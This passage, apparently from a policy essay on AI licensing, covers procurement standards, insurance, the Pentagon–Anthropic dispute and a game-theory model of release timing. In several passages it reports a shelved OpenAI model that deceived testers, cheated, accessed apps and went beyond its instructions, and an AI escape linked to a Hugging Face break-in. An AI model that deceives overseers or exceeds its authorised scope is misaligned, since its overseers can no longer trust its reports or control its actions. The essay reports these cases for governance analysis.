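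IEEE has written a standard to help them. IEEE 3119-2025, published in May 2025, is 177 pages long and tells public buyers how to purchase AI and automated decision systems. It differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in that it applies to the customer, not the supplier. The abstract of the approved draft describes these steps:

- define the problem that the system is supposed to solve;
- prepare the tender;
- evaluate the vendors and their products;
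- negotiate the contract;
- monitor the contract once the system is in use.

Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, told NASPO (2025), the association of American state purchasing officials, that the standard has more than 26 tools for carrying out the work. She believed it was the first of its kind. The standard took 44 months from IEEE's approval of the project in September 2021, slightly longer than ISO/IEC 42001 took.

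A story from the same interview shows why monitoring is on the list. An American city, apparently in Tennessee, fitted its rubbish trucks, which already drove down every street, with an AI system that looked for potholes. The system also began to report homeless people's camps, which nobody had intended. A certificate or licence issued before the purchase would probably not have prevented this, because the fault lay in how the system behaved in that city.

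Waters also warned about free trials. A vendor can offer a system for free, and by the time the agency has to pay, its staff may depend on it and find it hard to give up. If the agency never held a tender, it had no occasion to ask for a certificate. A licence would cover free products too if the law applied to supplying a model and not only to selling it.

Buyers have to do a lot of work to follow IEEE 3119. A state government could assemble a team from several departments, as Waters recommends, but a town with one purchasing officer could not. A certificate is much more useful to such a town, even if it proves less, because the town can request it in a single line of a tender. Some public and private tenders now mention ISO/IEC 42001 in this way, though there is no reliable count. In the EU, a public authority that requires a quality certificate generally has to accept equivalent evidence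 too, so a tender does not make a voluntary standard compulsory.

The main US federal rules on buying AI come from a White House memorandum of April 2025. It directs agencies to protect government data, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and favour American products. A second memorandum, from December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Neither memorandum requires certification to an ISO or IEEE standard.

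Federal purchasing rules for cloud security come much closer to a licence. A commercial cloud service generally needs authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before an agency can put government data on it. Independent assessors check the service against security controls published by NIST, and the government decides whether to accept the result. FedRAMP follows the sequence Glenn had in mind, from standard to audit to official permission, and it needed no treaty because it binds only the government's own agencies. A company without the authorisation can still sell to everyone else. Because FedRAMP focuses on protecting data, a model that could help someone make a weapon might pass easily.

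### Insurers

Insurers have a direct interest in safety because they pay when something goes wrong. After losses from ransomware rose sharply around 2020, many American insurers refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. They could be this specific because they had learned from thousands of claims how attackers got in.

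There are far fewer claims involving AI, and some insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. (The Insurance Services Office, which drafted the wording, is also known as ISO but is unrelated to the organisation in Geneva.) A business with this exclusion has to buy separate cover or bear any loss itself, which might make it choose its AI supplier more carefully.

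No large insurer appears to make ISO/IEC 42001 certification a general condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist American start-up, combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. It has more reason than an ordinary certifier to audit carefully, because approving a bad product could cost the insurer money. That incentive weakens if the company passes most of the risk to others.

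### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A powerful customer can also put pressure on a developer without a technical standard. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed about how Claude could be used on classified systems. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

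The department then moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The administration has been defending the designation in federal court, according to the Center for American Progress, which calls the fight unprecedented. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

The law behind such designations is meant to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary could sabotage. A designation can also affect defence contractors, who may have to stop using the product in their military work. Anthropic could not have avoided designation by passing an audit, because the dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model. The department can reasonably argue that a supplier should not choose which lawful missions the armed forces carry out, but it could have acted on that view by buying from someone else.

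The same department does have published criteria for cybersecurity. Since November 2025, it has been phasing in a programme under which contractors that handle sensitive information must meet NIST security requirements, in many cases checked by an accredited assessor. A contractor that fails can find out which requirement it missed and correct the problem. Public criteria of this kind would make it easier for a court to notice if a government punished a company for political reasons, though they would not prevent it.

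### Harm to people who are not buying

Buyers mostly want protection from their own losses, but the argument so far assumes that they want safety enough to pay for it. A bank will ask whether a model could leak its customers' data, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

Suppose 10,000 companies use a model, and a safer version would cost each of them $500 more a year, or $5 million in total. The safer version would cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would reduce the expected damage by $10 million a year, so the safer version is worth the extra cost to society as a whole. But if each company would lose $1 million in the disaster, its own expected saving is only $100 a year, so it would rationally choose the cheaper version. Even $100 overstates the saving, because one customer's choice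 would hardly affect what the developer sold to the other 9,999.

A label does not solve this problem. The companies in the example know exactly which version is safer, and they still don't buy it.

Liability would help if the developer expected to pay for the whole disaster. But few companies could pay $100 billion, and one that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to care whether a very large disaster becomes even larger. Insurance has the same limit, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $100 million or $100 billion.

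The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by making insurance compulsory. The operator of a large reactor must have $500 million of private cover for each site, and all operators share the cost of a worse accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The government can insist on this because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. An AI licence could include the same condition. Developers that had to pay for one another's disasters would have a good reason to watch one another, though the public would still bear the cost of any damage above the limit.

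Governments are a partial exception among buyers because they end up paying for disasters that no company can afford. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that did not let auditors examine all its models, including those used only internally. Its influence would depend on how much it spent. A developer that got 5% of its revenue from public contracts might give them up rather than agree to the audits.

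Finally, some buyers want an unsafe model. A criminal looking for help with a cyberattack would pay extra for a model without safeguards, and could use accurate safety labels to identify which models to avoid.

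## What a licence would change for developers

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it at once or spend longer making it safer. Waiting costs sales, and customers who go to a competitor may not come back. Releasing too early may lead to an accident that costs the developer money and damages its reputation. A licence affects both sides of this decision, mainly because competitors have to wait too.

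### The decision to release

Let *G* be what the developer gains by releasing now, including the money it saves on further testing. Let *p* be the chance of a serious accident if it releases now, *q* the smaller chance after more testing, and *L* the loss that the developer itself would bear. A developer that cares only about profit releases now if

*G* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

Suppose two developers each have a similar model ready (the figures are invented). Three more months of testing would cost $20 million and cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer responsible $10 billion, so testing would save it $300 million in expected losses. Over the next year, each developer would earn $1 billion if both released now and $900 million if both waited. If only one waited, it would earn $400 million and the other $1.5 billion. The table gives one developer's expected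 profit after testing costs and accident losses.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases now | $600 million | $1,100 million |
| Developer waits | $280 million | $780 million |

Whatever the rival does, the developer makes $320 million more by releasing now. So both release and earn $600 million each, although each would have earned $780 million if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to real AI companies.

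In the formula, *G* is $620 million if the developer decides alone, but only $120 million if both developers have to wait, because then neither can take the other's customers. The $300 million saving is less than the first figure but more than the second, so the developer would release early if deciding alone but would prefer to wait under a common rule.

A licence also has costs. Suppose an application costs $30 million, the authority refuses one application in ten, and a refusal means $500 million in lost sales. The developer's expected profit falls from $780 million to $700 million, which is still more than the $600 million it would expect without the licence. The developer would be worse off with the licence only if the chance of refusal rose above 30%.

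The developer would still be tempted to cheat, because releasing without a licence while its rival obeyed the rule would bring in $1.1 billion, $400 million more than complying. To deter this, a penalty would have to exceed $400 million if the authority caught every violation, and $800 million if it caught half of them.

If accidents at the two companies are independent, the chance of at least one accident falls from 7.8% to 2.0% when both wait. But customers also wait three months for a better product, and a common rule does not shorten that wait.

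The example works only if the rule covers every serious competitor. If the rival is abroad and can sell everywhere without a licence, the developer earns at most $250 million instead of $600 million. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this objection when he said "We can't pause" because China would not, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Requiring a licence to sell a model, as well as to develop one, would at least keep the unlicensed rival out of the home market.

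### Two companies that set their own limits

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company had found high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). By shelving it, OpenAI gave up an expected major improvement in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The improvement and the problem were related. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

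So OpenAI waited alone, which the developer in the example would not do. Its *G* was probably smaller, since it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. Its *L* was probably larger, because another incident so soon after the break-in at Hugging Face would have looked much worse. Staff matter too. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom argued that more of its researchers would otherwise have left (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

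A common licence probably wouldn't have changed the outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra. If the licensing authority had tested for deception, it could have made a rival with an equally deceptive model wait too, and OpenAI would have had to show that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, no longer had the problem. But the US government's rules for frontier models covered only cyber capabilities, so a model that was too deceptive for OpenAI might have met them. An authority that did test for deception would have needed a limit on how much to allow, and no standards body has agreed on one.

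Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever competitors did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported.

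This reasoning is similar to that in the example, and it is somewhat persuasive. But even in the example, one developer that waits alone lowers the chance of an accident from 7.8% to 5.0%. Anthropic could reply that its customers would move to a less careful company, whose model would then do more harm if it failed. That would reduce the benefit of pausing alone, but might not eliminate it.

A common licence would have weakened Anthropic's case for dropping the commitment, if it covered training as well as release. It would also have taken the final judgement away from the company. In August, Anthropic said that following the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. Days later, OpenAI announced a pause. Each company was judging its own models, and Axios noted that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

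More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for an international system that could slow AI development. OpenAI helped with the wording. Yet Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for compulsory outside audits in several states, according to Axios. When the government limited the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", RANE reported. A company can sincerely want a common rule and still dislike a particular one, but supporting an unspecified rule commits it to very little.

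On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested shared capability thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or how to pass. Until someone settles both, each developer can decide for itself that it has passed and keep racing the others.

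*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, goes further than a licence. If one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other developers also pause related work until they have adequate precautions. Under that scheme, OpenAI's discovery in September might have stopped some work at Anthropic and Google. A shared pause would remove most of the penalty for reporting a bad result, but it would also let one company's faulty test hold up the whole industry. Voluntary versions could also breach competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to delay their products. A legally required pause would largely avoid that problem.

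### How developers could avoid a licence

If a licence applies above a threshold, some developers will stop just below it. In France, many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49. A developer could similarly keep the computing power it uses for training just under a threshold. This is harmless, and even useful, if smaller models are safer. But a developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model many of the large one's abilities with much less computing power. The authority would have to count the large model's training too, or test the small model directly.

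A licence for release makes internal use more attractive. While a developer waits for a decision, it can use the model to write code and speed up its own research, so it loses less by waiting. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Internal use still exposes the public to an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In August, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But good monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's new system adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), which a less careful developer could avoid if nobody checked.

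Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider separate approvals for training a model, offering it through an API and publishing its weights. They compare this with nuclear power, where an operator has needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Separate approvals would cover more of the danger than a licence for release alone, but they could delay the developer at several points instead of one.

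If the law covers only companies that sell access, a developer can avoid needing a licence by publishing the model's weights. A developer like Anthropic would lose most of its income from the model by doing this, but a company that earns its money from advertising or chips would lose less. The authority needs to decide before publication, since withdrawing the licence later would not remove the copies.

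A developer can avoid a licence by moving to another country if the licence depends on where it trains the model, but much less easily if it depends on where customers use the model. A developer can also withdraw from the market that requires the licence. In 2024, Meta's terms for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 withheld permission from people and companies based in the EU. A strict licence in a small country might therefore reduce the number of models available there without making them safer.

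Finally, a developer can *split a product*. It might sell one model that finds flaws in software and another that writes code, each harmless enough not to need a licence, and leave customers to connect them. Splitting can also be good practice. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers when it released the rest. An authority would want to allow such a split, but it would have to check that ordinary users could not recover the withheld abilities.

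### Who checks: New York City's hiring law

Weak enforcement can make an audit requirement easy to avoid, as may have happened with New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools. The 2024 study *Null Compliance* found few published audits but could not determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many used exempt tools.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

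The 17 are only possible violations, so the true rate of compliance is still unknown. But waiting for complaints was a poor method, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved. A frontier licence would cover far fewer companies, and the public release of a major model would be obvious. Internal use, like the use of hiring tools, is hard for outsiders to detect. An authority that waited for complaints about it would depend almost entirely on employees willing to report their own company.

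### Delay and barriers to entry

Critics say that licences slow down useful products and protect the companies that already have them. Both things can happen, as medicine shows.

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration typically took more than two years to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for working to deadlines. The usual target for a new type of drug is now ten months after the agency accepts the application, or six for a priority drug. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most 56,000. So the earlier delays were harmful, and the agency could shorten them without giving up the licensing requirement.

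In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues (2012) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of the analysis. If the effect is real, reviewers may be rushing difficult cases, and AI regulators might do the same under a much tighter deadline.

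Licensing decisions would need a deadline, because even ten months is far too long for a frontier model. A ten-month wait would have kept GPT-6 Astra off the market until July 2027, when the model would probably have been obsolete. Mark and Scher think that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and that approval would need new legislation. A legislature could, for example, set a limit of 30 days, with one extension if the authority gave specific reasons. It would also have to decide what happens when the authority misses the deadline. Automatic approval would protect developers from a regulator that fails to act, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the regulator was short of staff.

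In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to market in the United States waited 34% longer for approval, about seven months, than the companies that followed. Small firms were less likely to be first. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell noticeably once the regulator published objective guidelines. This is one of the better arguments for standards in an AI licence, since a developer that knows which tests to run can prepare before it applies.

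The cost of an audit is probably a smaller barrier for frontier developers. An audit at AVERI's second level might cost $1 million or more, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model but would ruin a start-up with $2 million in revenue. But most start-ups build on other companies' models, so the law could require a licence for the underlying model and exempt ordinary applications. The exemption should depend on what a model can do, not on the size of the company, or a small team could legally release a very dangerous model without a licence. The authority could also reduce its fees for small applicants. The FDA, for example, charges more than $4 million to review a new drug but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

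*Staged release* reduces the burden of delay while keeping the safeguard. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems before more people had the model (Semafor, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Wider access followed within days, which left little time to learn from the first stage. A licence could set conditions for moving to the next stage, such as a certain number of attempted attacks without a serious failure. Early customers would still get an advantage over their competitors, so the authority would need public rules for choosing them.

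### Rewarding documents or results

A licence can depend on a developer's procedures or on how its model performs, and these give developers quite different reasons to spend money.

If an authority required filters to block 95% of harmful requests in a specified test, a developer whose filters block 80% would have to improve them, and could use the cheapest method that works. A developer at 96% would gain nothing by going further, and both might be tempted to train their filters for that particular test. Because the authority could refuse them a licence, both would have a reason to do safety work before promising customers a release date, but also a reason to hide bad results.

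Under a process-based licence, a developer whose own procedure accepted 80% could get the licence without improving anything. The developer would mostly spend money on compliance staff and records, a largely fixed cost that a big company can bear more easily. Such a licence is still useful where nobody has a good test, and it is more predictable for the developer.

ISO/IEC 42001 would create a process-based incentive and would have little effect on the decision to release. Its certificate is not tied to a particular model, so two certified developers with new models could both release them at once. In the example, *G* would still be $620 million, and both would still release too early. An ISO test method could support a performance-based licence, but only if the government set a limit and required each new model to meet it before release.

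OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on a judgement about results. If OpenAI had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor could have checked whether it applied its own limit on deception. But if managers had relaxed that limit in September and recorded their reasons, OpenAI could probably have released the model in October and kept the certificate.
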